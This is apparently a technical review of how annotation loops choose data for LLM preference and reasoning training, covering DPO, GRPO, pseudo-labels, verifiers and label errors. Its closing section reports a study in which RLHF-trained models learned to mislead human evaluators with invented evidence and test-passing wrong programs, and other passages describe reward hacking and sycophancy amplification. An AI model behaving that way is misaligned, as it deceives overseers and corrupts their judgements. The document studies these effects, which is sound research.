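In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested selection in online DPO, where the model in training writes the answers and learns directly from the labelled pairs. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three tasks: avoiding harm, being helpful and following instructions. Reward models and models from the GPT-5 family simulated the annotators. Most results are averages of three runs.

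Their selection rule, based on Muldrew and colleagues' method, keeps the prompts with the highest answer entropy, then takes the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. In their results, random selection had a higher average win rate than this rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, annotator and model. The table gives some examples. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement over the model before DPO. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

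| Task and annotator | Model | Win rate: random | Win rate: selected | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 | 0.490 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.581 | 0.516 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Avoiding harm, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Avoiding harm, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.609 | 0.615 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
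| Avoiding harm, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.759 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.807 | 0.439 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

With GPT-5 models as annotators, random selection had the higher win rate every time. With Skywork, a strong reward model, the selection method made little difference in many cases.

Selection seemed to help most where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B learned to avoid harm using either the Beaver or DeBERTa reward model, random sampling led to large average losses of accuracy, and selection avoided them. One Gemma-2B run collapsed into giving only empty answers, yet its win rate rose above 0.70 because the reward model scored them well. But with only three runs, a single collapse can account for a large difference. In the last row of the table, selection, not random sampling, had the large average loss.

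Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without it, or 20.2 times as long. That is a large slowdown when a model supplies the labels almost instantly, but it would matter less with live annotators. If people take an hour to label a batch, another three minutes of computing adds only 5%.

### Why the results differ

The three 2026 experiments differ in much more than the selection rule:

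| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the answers | The model in training | 30 other models | The model in training |
| When the language model learns | As labels arrive | After all the labels are in | As labels arrive |
| How it learns | Through a reward model | DPO | DPO |
| Choice of prompts | None | None | Highest entropy |
| Choice of pairs | Largest disagreement | Nine methods compared | Largest gap in implicit reward |
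| Result compared with random pairs | Better | Disagreement worse for DPO, large gaps better | No consistent gain |

The most important difference is probably the reward model. A pair that helps show what annotators want may be a poor example for the language model to imitate. Asghari and colleagues can use uncertain pairs to improve the reward model and then train the language model largely on other pairs, while DPO has to use the same pair for both purposes. This fits Melikidze and colleagues' finding that choosing pairs with the largest disagreement did much worse than choosing at random for DPO, but not for reward models.

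It doesn't explain why selecting by largest disagreement only matched random selection for their reward models, when that method had helped in Asghari and colleagues' experiment. The source of the answers may be part of the reason. Answers from one model are often alike, so selecting for disagreement avoids wasted comparisons such as "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." Answers from 30 models of very different sizes vary a lot, so even random pairs are more informative.

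Online training also creates more opportunities to use uncertainty. As the language model changes, it writes answers unlike those the reward model has seen, and disagreement can show where new labels are needed. But Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain when they trained online. They suggest that a capable model needs little steering and that its own answers are varied enough for random pairs to work well. That can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues' model was larger than any that Oh and colleagues used and still benefited from selection.

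The meaning of "uncertain" also differs between papers. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, but then chose pairs it already separated clearly. By contrast, *CoAct* (2026) describes the pair-selection step of Muldrew and colleagues' method as taking the pairs with the lowest certainty. Tests presented as using the same approach can therefore send opposite kinds of pairs to annotators.

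Large gaps in implicit reward also differ from the large gaps that worked for Melikidze and colleagues, which came from a separate reward model. An implicit reward reflects what DPO has already taught the model. If the gap is 2, a label that agrees with it updates the model with a strength of only 0.12, compared with 0.5 for a gap of 0. Oh and colleagues' rule therefore tends to pick pairs from which the model has little left to learn, unless the label contradicts the gap. Melikidze and colleagues began DPO only after collecting all the labels, so every pair started at a strength of 0.5.

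The entropy scores in Oh and colleagues' rule have the same length bias as sequence probability, so they favour prompts with long answers. The experiment also used LoRA, and in Zhang, Wu and colleagues' tests on written answers, LoRA removed the benefit of uncertainty sampling.

"Largest disagreement" has two definitions. Asghari and colleagues calculate each head's prediction for a pair, then measure how much the predictions vary. Melikidze and colleagues calculate a separate range for each answer's reward, then combine the ranges. Suppose one reward model gives A and B rewards of 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both put A ahead by 1 and predict that it wins 73% of the time, so they don't disagree by Asghari and colleagues' measure. If each range extends one standard deviation either side of the mean, Melikidze and colleagues' measure puts the probability anywhere from 27% to 95%.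 Their version could waste labels on pairs like this, which may have contributed to its poor results.

### What live annotators could change

None of the three experiments used live annotators. People could probably label large-gap pairs quickly and reliably, but a reward model or a simple rule about which model wrote the answer might also label many of them correctly. It could make more sense to have people label only the pairs on which reward models disagree, use those labels to improve the reward model, and let the reward model supply large-gap pairs for training. Asghari and colleagues' method already divides the work this way, but with a simulated annotator instead of people.

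People also make systematic mistakes, which the random choices of Asghari and colleagues' simulated annotator can't reproduce. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries, but the model learned to copy the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers thought annotators under time pressure had favoured copied sentences because copying was an easy sign of accuracy. Pairs on which reward models disagree may take more thought to judge, so selecting them could make annotators more tempted to take such shortcuts.

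## Training on answers and error reports for reasoning problems

Annotators can help a model learn to reason by supplying correct final answers or error reports. Correct answers suit GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times. The model learns most from an answer when some of its attempts are right and others are wrong, so a selection rule has to predict which problems will produce that mix. Simple uncertainty scores have mostly predicted this poorly.

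### When an answer is useful to GRPO

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, in which some attempts are right and others are wrong. If k of the G attempts are right, training moves the model towards the right attempts and away from the wrong ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the strength of this push is:

√[k(G − k)] ÷ G

With eight attempts, the strength is 0.50 if four are right, 0.33 if only one is right and 0 if none are. One right attempt therefore gives two-thirds of the strength of an even split, so having both right and wrong attempts in a group matters more than having equal numbers of each.

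If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, a formula that Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) give in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* For groups of eight:

| Model's success rate on the problem | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |

A low success rate can come from a poor prompt as well as from hard problems. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model got 0.08% of its answers to school mathematics problems right with one prompt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight contain no right answer. A better prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. It therefore makes sense to fix the prompt before paying anyone for answers.

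*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several training methods that work around groups with identical rewards, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces these groups with new samples. This makes better use of computing time but doesn't save labels, because software usually needs the correct answer to tell whether the rewards are identical. However, if all eight attempts at a problem give the same answer, they will get the same reward whatever the correct answer is, so a loop can skip that problem without a label. Attempts that give different answers may still get identical rewards, because they can all be wrong.

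### Whether to label the hardest problems

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) argue that a limited budget should go to the problems the model fails most often. They used GRPO to train three models on the easiest, the hardest, a medium-difficulty or a random tenth of the available problems. The two tasks were solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and tracking objects as people swap them. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

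| Task | Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Swapped objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swapped objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Swapped objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Pikus and colleagues summarise the gains as up to 47% from hard problems and 3 to 15% from easy ones, although the largest gain in their table is 39.4 points. On GSM8K, training on hard problems worked much better than training on easy ones, but an annotation loop has to beat random selection, and hard problems did so by only one to five points. Their advantage over random selection was larger on the swapped-objects task, at 4 to 15 points, but that task had only 125 training problems. Each model trained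 on about 12 of them and was tested on another 125.

To explain the results, Pikus and colleagues counted how often training produced a mixed group. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 34% of steps with the hardest problems, 19% with random ones and 4% with the easiest. The easy problems soon became useless because the model solved them every time. Mixed groups can't fully explain the results, though, because medium problems on GSM8K produced slightly more of them than random problems for all three models, yet led to smaller gains.

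Other experiments found that the hardest problems were the worst choice. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on the hardest 30% of MATH, a set of more advanced problems. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 68.3% accuracy, compared with 70.8% when trained on a random 30%. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 57.8%, compared with 62.2%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) likewise reports the largest gains from problems of medium difficulty and the smallest from problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. Leaving out the problems it had always failed gave better results than training on the full set.

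These findings are compatible if the hardest problems are not equally hard across models and datasets. The models could still solve some of the hardest tenth of GSM8K, since it produced mixed groups in about 30–40% of steps. The hardest MATH problems may have produced far fewer. In competitive programming, *DRIVE* (2025) found that a larger share of hard problems in a second stage of training improved results on every benchmark, so the right level of difficulty may also rise as a model improves.

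Very hard problems carry a further risk, because a rare success may be a lucky guess. If one attempt in eight is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each right attempt when half are right, and so pushes the model strongly towards whatever that attempt did. In one example from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty*, the model answered a geometry problem with the number 40 and no reasoning, and the software rewarded it because the answer was correct. Training on single problems of this kind sometimes left the model worse than before.

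### Measuring difficulty without the answers

Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty by having the model attempt each problem five or ten times and counting the correct attempts. This requires the correct answer to every problem in the pool, so a developer must pay for all the labels before learning which tenth is hardest. The experiment therefore shows which labelled problems to train on, but not which unlabelled ones to send to annotators.

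Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues' *sGPO* (2026) counts how many of the model's eight attempts at each problem are right. It drops the problems the model nearly always solves and most of those it never solves, then makes more attempts at hard problems than at easy ones. This cut the total computing needed by a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 but did not reduce the number of labels needed.

Measuring a problem's difficulty from a few attempts is also noisy. Chakma and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model on 1,023 MATH problems, counting a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. They estimate that two separate measurements, each using eight attempts per problem, would agree on only 63% of the problems rated hard in either one. Reaching 90% agreement would take about 242 attempts per problem. The noise may matter less for training than for classifying individual problems.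 Two difficulty rules that removed very different amounts of useful training data produced models that scored within one percentage point of each other, although the test couldn't rule out smaller effects.

Uncertainty scores can be computed without answers, so Yi and colleagues tested whether these scores could replace the count. In one version, they chose 30% of the problems before training. In the other, they used the current model to choose 30% of each batch during training. Both versions used existing answers to simulate the annotator. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

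| Selection rule | Qwen 7B: before | Qwen 7B: during | Qwen 3B: before | Qwen 3B: during | Llama 8B: before | Llama 8B: during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.8 | 68.2 | 62.2 | 58.8 | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| Highest perplexity | 71.0 | 72.1 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| Highest entropy | 70.3 | 71.8 | 62.9 | 62.8 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| All problems | 73.2 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

Choosing problems by uncertainty before training worked no better than choosing them at random. When problems were chosen during training, both scores beat random selection for every model, by up to four points. This may be because the scores stay current as the model changes, whereas a problem chosen at the start may soon become too easy.

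Choosing 30% of each batch saves fewer labels than it appears to. Over 50 steps with batches of 256 problems, it makes about 3,840 selections. If few were repeats, annotators would have to answer around half of the dataset's 7,500 problems.

Yi and colleagues also propose a rule that favours problems where the model is confident in its right attempts and unsure of its wrong ones. Selecting problems this way worked better than random selection both before and during training, and selecting them during training nearly matched training on all the problems. But the rule can't guide annotators either, because it requires knowing which attempts are right.

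### When majority votes replace answers

A developer could avoid paying for answers by treating the model's most common answer as correct. The software samples several attempts, picks an answer by majority vote and rewards the attempts that match it. The chosen answer is a *pseudo-label*, a label the model produced itself.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, compared training on pseudo-labels chosen by vote with training on true answers. The models trained on pseudo-labels improved at first, then rapidly got worse. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels had been falling for some time before the collapse. When a wrong answer wins the vote, GRPO makes it more probable, so it wins by a larger margin next time, and correct minority answers gradually disappear.

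To check that wrong votes were the cause, Wang and colleagues used the true answers to remove those votes from training, and the models then remained stable. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, in which training settles on popular but wrong answers and stops improving the model.

### How much a true answer would change

Wang and colleagues suggest paying for true answers where a pseudo-label would mislead training the most. They calculate the advantages of a group of attempts twice, once with the true answer and once with the majority vote, and treat each set of advantages as a vector. The value of the label is the distance between the two vectors:

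distance = √[Σ (true advantage − pseudo-label advantage)²]

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times. Five attempts give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer, and one gives a different wrong answer.

| Attempts | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | True reward | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the popular wrong answer | 1 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Two with the right answer | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | 1.73 |
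| One with another wrong answer | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

The squared differences add up to 5 × 1.83 + 2 × 9.14 + 0.51 = 27.9, so the distance is the square root, about 5.3. The largest possible distance with eight attempts is 5.7, when the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Here they are nearly opposite, so training on the vote would mostly undo what training on the true answer would teach.

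If none of the eight attempts were right, every true advantage would be 0 and the distance would be about 2.8. The label would then stop the model from learning a wrong answer but couldn't show it a right one. If the popular answer were right, the two vectors would be identical, so the distance would be 0 and the label would add nothing.

The distance can be large even when the model looks confident. If seven attempts agree on a wrong answer and the eighth is right, the distance is 5.7, the maximum. The entropy of those answers is 0.54 bits, compared with 1.30 bits in the example above, so an entropy rule would rank this problem lower. The label is valuable because training on the majority vote would teach the model to drop its only right answer.

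This works only if the model sometimes finds the right answer. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, both vectors are zero and so is the distance between them. GRPO can't correct such a mistake even when given the true answer, although an annotator could write out a full solution for supervised fine-tuning.

The difficulty is that a seven-to-one majority is usually right, in which case the label is worthless. And the distance itself can't be calculated until someone has supplied the answer. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, therefore predicts it with two small classifiers. They use the model's internal features, the lengths of the attempts and how the answers are split:

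1. The first classifier estimates the probability that the majority vote is right. The problems with the most reliable votes, usually a quarter of the batch, keep their pseudo-labels, with less weight where the vote is less certain.
2. For the remaining problems, the second classifier estimates how many of the minority attempts would be right if the majority were wrong. This gives an expected distance.
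3. The problems with the largest expected distances go to the annotator, up to the label budget. The method drops the rest from training.

In the example, the distance is 2.8 if none of the three minority attempts is right, 4.9 if one is and 5.3 if two are. If the second classifier assigns these cases probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the expected distance is 4.0. Both classifiers learn from the labels collected in earlier steps.

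### Results with a fifth of the labels

Wang and colleagues tested CARE on about 17,400 mathematics problems. Up to 20% of the problems could be labelled, with an existing dataset supplying the labels in place of a human annotator. The table shows average accuracy on six other problem sets. The scores seem to come from the best point in each training run, before any collapse, which would explain why training on votes alone still looks useful.

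| Labels used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true, largest actual distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

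Training with true answers to every problem improved results over training with true answers to a random 20% of problems. CARE achieved almost 90% of this improvement for the 8B model and about 55% for the 4B model. Choosing problems by entropy gave results similar to choosing them at random, and neither was consistently better than using no true answers.

Selection explains only part of CARE's advantage. The other methods with a 20% budget trained on majority votes for the remaining 80% of problems, including all the wrong votes, while CARE dropped the votes it classified as unreliable. That is probably why CARE beat even the rule that selected problems by their actual distance, a rule no real annotation loop could use. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods only on their true answers, all of them improved, though CARE still did better than most.

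Two further tests suggest that selection helped. Replacing the second classifier with a random choice lowered CARE's scores. In an earlier experiment, every rule was limited to problems where the majority was wrong, so none had an advantage in finding mistakes. Choosing by actual distance still gave the largest gain, and training with the other rules still collapsed.

The differences were much larger on logic puzzles. The 4B model scored 85% with CARE, 30% with random selection and 13% with entropy, compared with 90% when it had every true answer. With the 8B model, entropy beat random selection, 30% to 11%, but CARE reached 91%. The selection rule can matter much more on tasks where pseudo-labels are often wrong.

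CARE would be awkward to run with human annotators. It processes 64 problems at a time, so a 20% budget requires about 13 answers at each of roughly 540 training steps. The 4B run took about 22 hours with instant labels. If annotators needed ten minutes per step, waiting would add 90 hours. Larger batches would reduce interruptions, but the model's attempts would be more out of date by the time the answers arrived.

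### Error reports from live experts

A solution can reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to read a worked solution and identify the first wrong step. They ran it on 674,000 mathematics solutions from a public dataset that relied on final answers to check quality, and the model flagged about 53,700. Human reviewers examined 50 of these and judged 88% of the flags valid, which suggests that about 7% of the dataset contains faulty reasoning.

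Wu and colleagues trained this verifier in an annotation loop with live experts. Another model first condensed each long solution into a short series of steps, leaving out dead ends and repeated calculations. The current verifier then checked the solution several times, each time identifying the first wrong step or finding no error. The *consistency score* is the share of checks that gave the most common verdict.

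About 80% of each batch came from the lowest-scoring solutions. For these, the most common verdict appeared in less than a quarter of the checks in the first stage and less than half in the second. The other 20% came from a random sample of high-scoring solutions, to catch errors that the verifier missed with high confidence.

The score doesn't distinguish disagreement about where an error is from disagreement about whether there is one. If four out of ten checks name step 2, three name step 3 and three name step 4, the consistency is only 0.4, although every check found an error. Selecting such a case could waste an expert's time if the verifier only has to accept or reject solutions, but it may be a good choice if the verifier has to find the error.

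Three experts examined each selected solution with the help of a reference solution. The label counted only if all three found the solution correct, or if at least two placed the first error within two steps of each other. This kept unreliable labels out of the training data, but when the experts couldn't agree, three people spent time on a solution that produced no label. This is likely to happen more often when the loop selects solutions that are hard to check.

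An expert's report gives the location of the error and a brief reason, but not a full check of every step. To turn these reports into training data, Wu and colleagues had the verifier and other strong models write many full checks, then kept those whose verdicts matched the experts'. They also trained the verifier with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of −1 if it misjudged whether the solution contained an error. Otherwise, the reward decreased with the distance between the step it named and the step with the error.

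The loop produced more than 40,000 expert annotations. The table shows F1 scores on Wu and colleagues' own test set of about 2,200 solutions.

| What the verifier had to do | Base model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an error, without a reference answer | 75.5 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 83.1 |
| Detect an error, with a reference answer | 81.7 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 86.2 |
| Find the exact step, without a reference answer | 71.1 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

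The first stage brought no improvement, and the verifier got better at finding the exact step only at the end. The final verifier detected errors better than much larger open models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 73.6 without a reference answer.

None of the runs had experts label randomly chosen solutions, so the results don't establish whether choosing uncertain ones helped. The rise from 75.5 to 83.1 reflects the combined effect of expert labels and further training. Some of it may also have come from the checks written by other models or from the reinforcement learning.

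The test set may also overstate the improvement on ordinary solutions. It came from the annotated data, which the loop was designed to fill with cases that were difficult for earlier verifiers. On ProcessBench, a separate set of solutions that experts had checked for errors, the F1 score for detecting an error without a reference answer rose from 91.1 to 93.8. This gain was smaller than the one on the test set, but a score that starts above 90 also has less room to rise.

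## How labelling errors carry into later rounds

A wrong label can harm later rounds because the model trained on it helps choose the next cases and may also write the next answers. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, while systematic ones can teach the model the wrong goal.

Occasional random label flips make the better answer win less often, but it still wins most comparisons, so with enough labels the model still learns the right order. A systematic error can reverse the order. Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, but B is longer, and the actual annotators' preference for longer answers adds 1 to B's reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. A's chance of winning falls from 70% to 46%, and more labels from these annotators only strengthen the evidence that B is better.

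*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models absorb systematic errors, especially when shared working conditions bias annotators in the same direction. In its example, the preference for one of two equally good answers shifts only from 50% to 53%, but training the language model can make that shift more visible in the model's output.

Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that a systematic shift in the labels barely affected their accuracy. A shift that moves every grade the same way can leave the order of the answers intact. Random errors did more damage: accuracy on RewardBench was 0.804 with 25% of the labels randomised, 0.757 with 50%, and 0.532, close to chance, with 100%. The dangerous errors are those tied to a feature the model can produce more of, such as length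 or a confident tone.

### One error through three rounds

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A language model gives plain answers 80% of the time and padded ones, which are longer and more confident but no better, 20% of the time. When annotators compare a padded answer with an equally good plain one, they choose the padded one 60% of the time. Each round then has four steps:

1. *Labels.* Annotators record a 60–40 preference for padding.
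2. *Reward model.* It learns to score padded answers higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.
3. *New outputs.* Training favours high-scoring answers. At a moderate training strength of 2, it multiplies the odds of a padded answer by e^(2 × 0.41), or 2.25.
4. *New selection.* The next pairs for annotators come from the retrained model.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
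| Padded answers | 20% | 36% | 56% | 74% |
| Random pairs with two padded answers | 4% | 13% | 31% | 55% |

If the annotators had made only random mistakes, they would have split evenly between equally good answers, and the share of padded answers would have stayed at 20%.

Selecting uncertain pairs offers little protection. Once every member of an ensemble has learned to favour padding, they agree on pairs of one padded and one plain answer, so a largest-disagreement rule is unlikely to pick those pairs. A near-tie rule might pick a padded answer and a slightly better plain one, but the same annotators would split evenly on that pair and confirm the mistake. By the end, more than half of all random pairs contain no plain answer, and even an unbiased expert's labels on those pairs couldn't correct the preference for padding.

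Sending only uncertain pairs to a stronger judge can also miss errors that the reward model makes with confidence. Xu and colleagues' system treats pairs close to the reward model's training data as certain and accepts the model's ranking of them, though that ranking may reflect a bias learned from the same data. They also report that a leading reward model ranked only 46.6% of pairs correctly on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can judge answers without being swayed by style. Guessing would get 50%.

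If annotators label sarcastic comments as hostile, a classifier becomes confident in that label, so uncertainty sampling stops selecting those comments and the error persists. But the share of sarcastic comments in the pool doesn't grow, because the classifier doesn't write them.

The growth in the table also depends on each round starting from the previous round's model. If every round started from the original model, padding would stay at 36%. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that restarting from the base model was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the model could improve. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) In those simulations, models exploited flaws in the reward model less with each round, with gains levelling off after three. But the labels came from a model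 whose judgements the experiment treated as correct. New labels can correct a reward model's errors when the annotators are right, but not when the annotators are the source of those errors.

### How training enlarges a bias

The arithmetic in the illustration follows Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. In an idealised version of training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(s × r), where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of training. If p is the share of answers that have some unwanted feature, training changes it by:

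p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(s × r) over answers with the feature, m₀ is its average over answers without the feature, and Z is its average over all answers. In the first round of the illustration, the share of answers with padding rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.25 − 1) ÷ 1.25 = 0.16, from 20% to 36%.

The factor p × (1 − p) could matter a great deal in an annotation loop. The same reward gap would raise a feature's share from 50% to 69%, but from 2% to only about 4%. Selection rules that favour prompts with varied answers may therefore concentrate training where a bias changes the model most. This is an inference from Shapira and colleagues' formula, since they did not study selection rules.

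They also show that a reward model can favour correcting the user even if annotators usually prefer agreement, because a few firm rejections of false claims can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the choices, the model's overall preference depends on the average log-odds of annotators choosing the agreeing answer. Suppose they choose it 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth. The nine pairs contribute 0.20 each and the tenth contributes −2.94, so the average is −0.11, which favours correction.

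Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake over answers that correct it. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, generated 64 answers of each kind per prompt, and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment covered one round of optimisation and collected no new labels.

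*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which a slight preference for longer answers in the data similarly became much stronger after RLHF.

### Experiments that vary the error rate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect DPO. An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined the right choice in each pair, and they used it to train a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and dialogue. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, in three ways:

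- They flipped labels completely at random.
- They made errors more likely when two answers had similar rewards.
- They added random noise to each answer's reward before comparing the answers.

The type of error made no significant difference at a given error rate. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate against the original model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong and did harm at 50%. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that crowdworkers' preferences disagree with experts' 19–37% of the time, so selecting harder pairs could raise the error rate in some datasets to the range where further errors do much more harm.

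Dropping the pairs with similar rewards helped against the second and third types of error, even when it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are equally common in all pairs. The filter used the true rewards, which developers don't have. It also removes the near-ties that uncertainty sampling would send to annotators.

None of the three error types favours a particular feature, and most later experiments have also used random flips. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps up to 30% of pairs at random, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) flips 20–40%. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ordinary DPO's win rate against a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30%. The paper's method, which gives less weight to labels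 estimated to be unreliable, had win rates of 53.4% and 55.1% at the same flip rates. Because it beat DPO trained on unflipped labels, some of its advantage must come from something other than undoing the flips.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used a different kind of label, which marks the stronger of two preferences, and randomly flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of these labels. At 50%, win rates dropped, but one version of the method became slightly more accurate on held-out comparisons. A test of how well a model ranks existing answers can therefore fail to show that the answers it writes have become worse.

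*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closest of these experiments to testing systematic error, because the chance that a label is flipped depends on features of the case, such as length. DPO and SimPO lost accuracy fastest. Losses designed for noisy labels held up moderately well, and a method that learns which cases are likely to have flipped labels did best. That method may still miss a bias linked to a feature its developers didn't include.

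### Wrong labels inside a loop

Al Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, tested the effect of wrong labels by training image classifiers in a loop where a simulated annotator labelled the most uncertain cases, those with the smallest margins. Choosing cases this way worked better than choosing them at random when the labels were clean, but worse when a moderate share of the labels were wrong. Al Forhad and Shi think this is because the selected cases have more influence on the decision boundary, so mistakes on them harm the model more. Their simulated annotator was no more likely to err on selected cases than on random ones. If real annotators find the selected cases harder, the harm could be greater.

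Labelling errors may do less harm to text classifiers built on pretrained language models. In *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning for Text Classification with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), replacing up to 20% of the annotator's labels with random wrong ones only slightly lowered the accuracy of the paper's main method.

A wrong label can also mislead the selection rule directly. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, studied rules that spread labels over the pool. Such a rule treats the area around a labelled case as covered, so it may not return there even if the label is wrong. Their method removes suspect labels before each selection so that the rule can select from those areas again. It can identify suspect labels by training several simple classifiers on different parts of the labelled data and flagging any label that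 fewer than half of them agree with.

Returning to an area backfires if annotators find everything there hard, because the loop uses more of its labelling budget where labels are least reliable. Shafir and colleagues therefore lower the priority of areas near suspect labels, and lower it further when the estimated error rate is higher. Their method improved results on several image datasets with simulated annotators, but it selected cases for coverage rather than uncertainty.

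### When people approve more wrong answers

Training can also make a model's answers harder for annotators to judge correctly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge models' answers from before and after training. In one task, 35 evaluators saw a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

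For the passage questions, one reward model was trained on judgements of similar arguments and another on general chat preferences. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because the students usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate: before | Evaluators' error rate: after | Wrong outputs approved: before | Wrong outputs approved: after |
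|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the students' tests.

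If a loop collected its next labels on these outputs, majority voting could make the labels less accurate, because the majority will tend to be wrong when each annotator is more likely than not to approve a wrong answer.

However, the cause of the change is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the passages were cut so short in training that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could increase its reward mainly by sounding convincing. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

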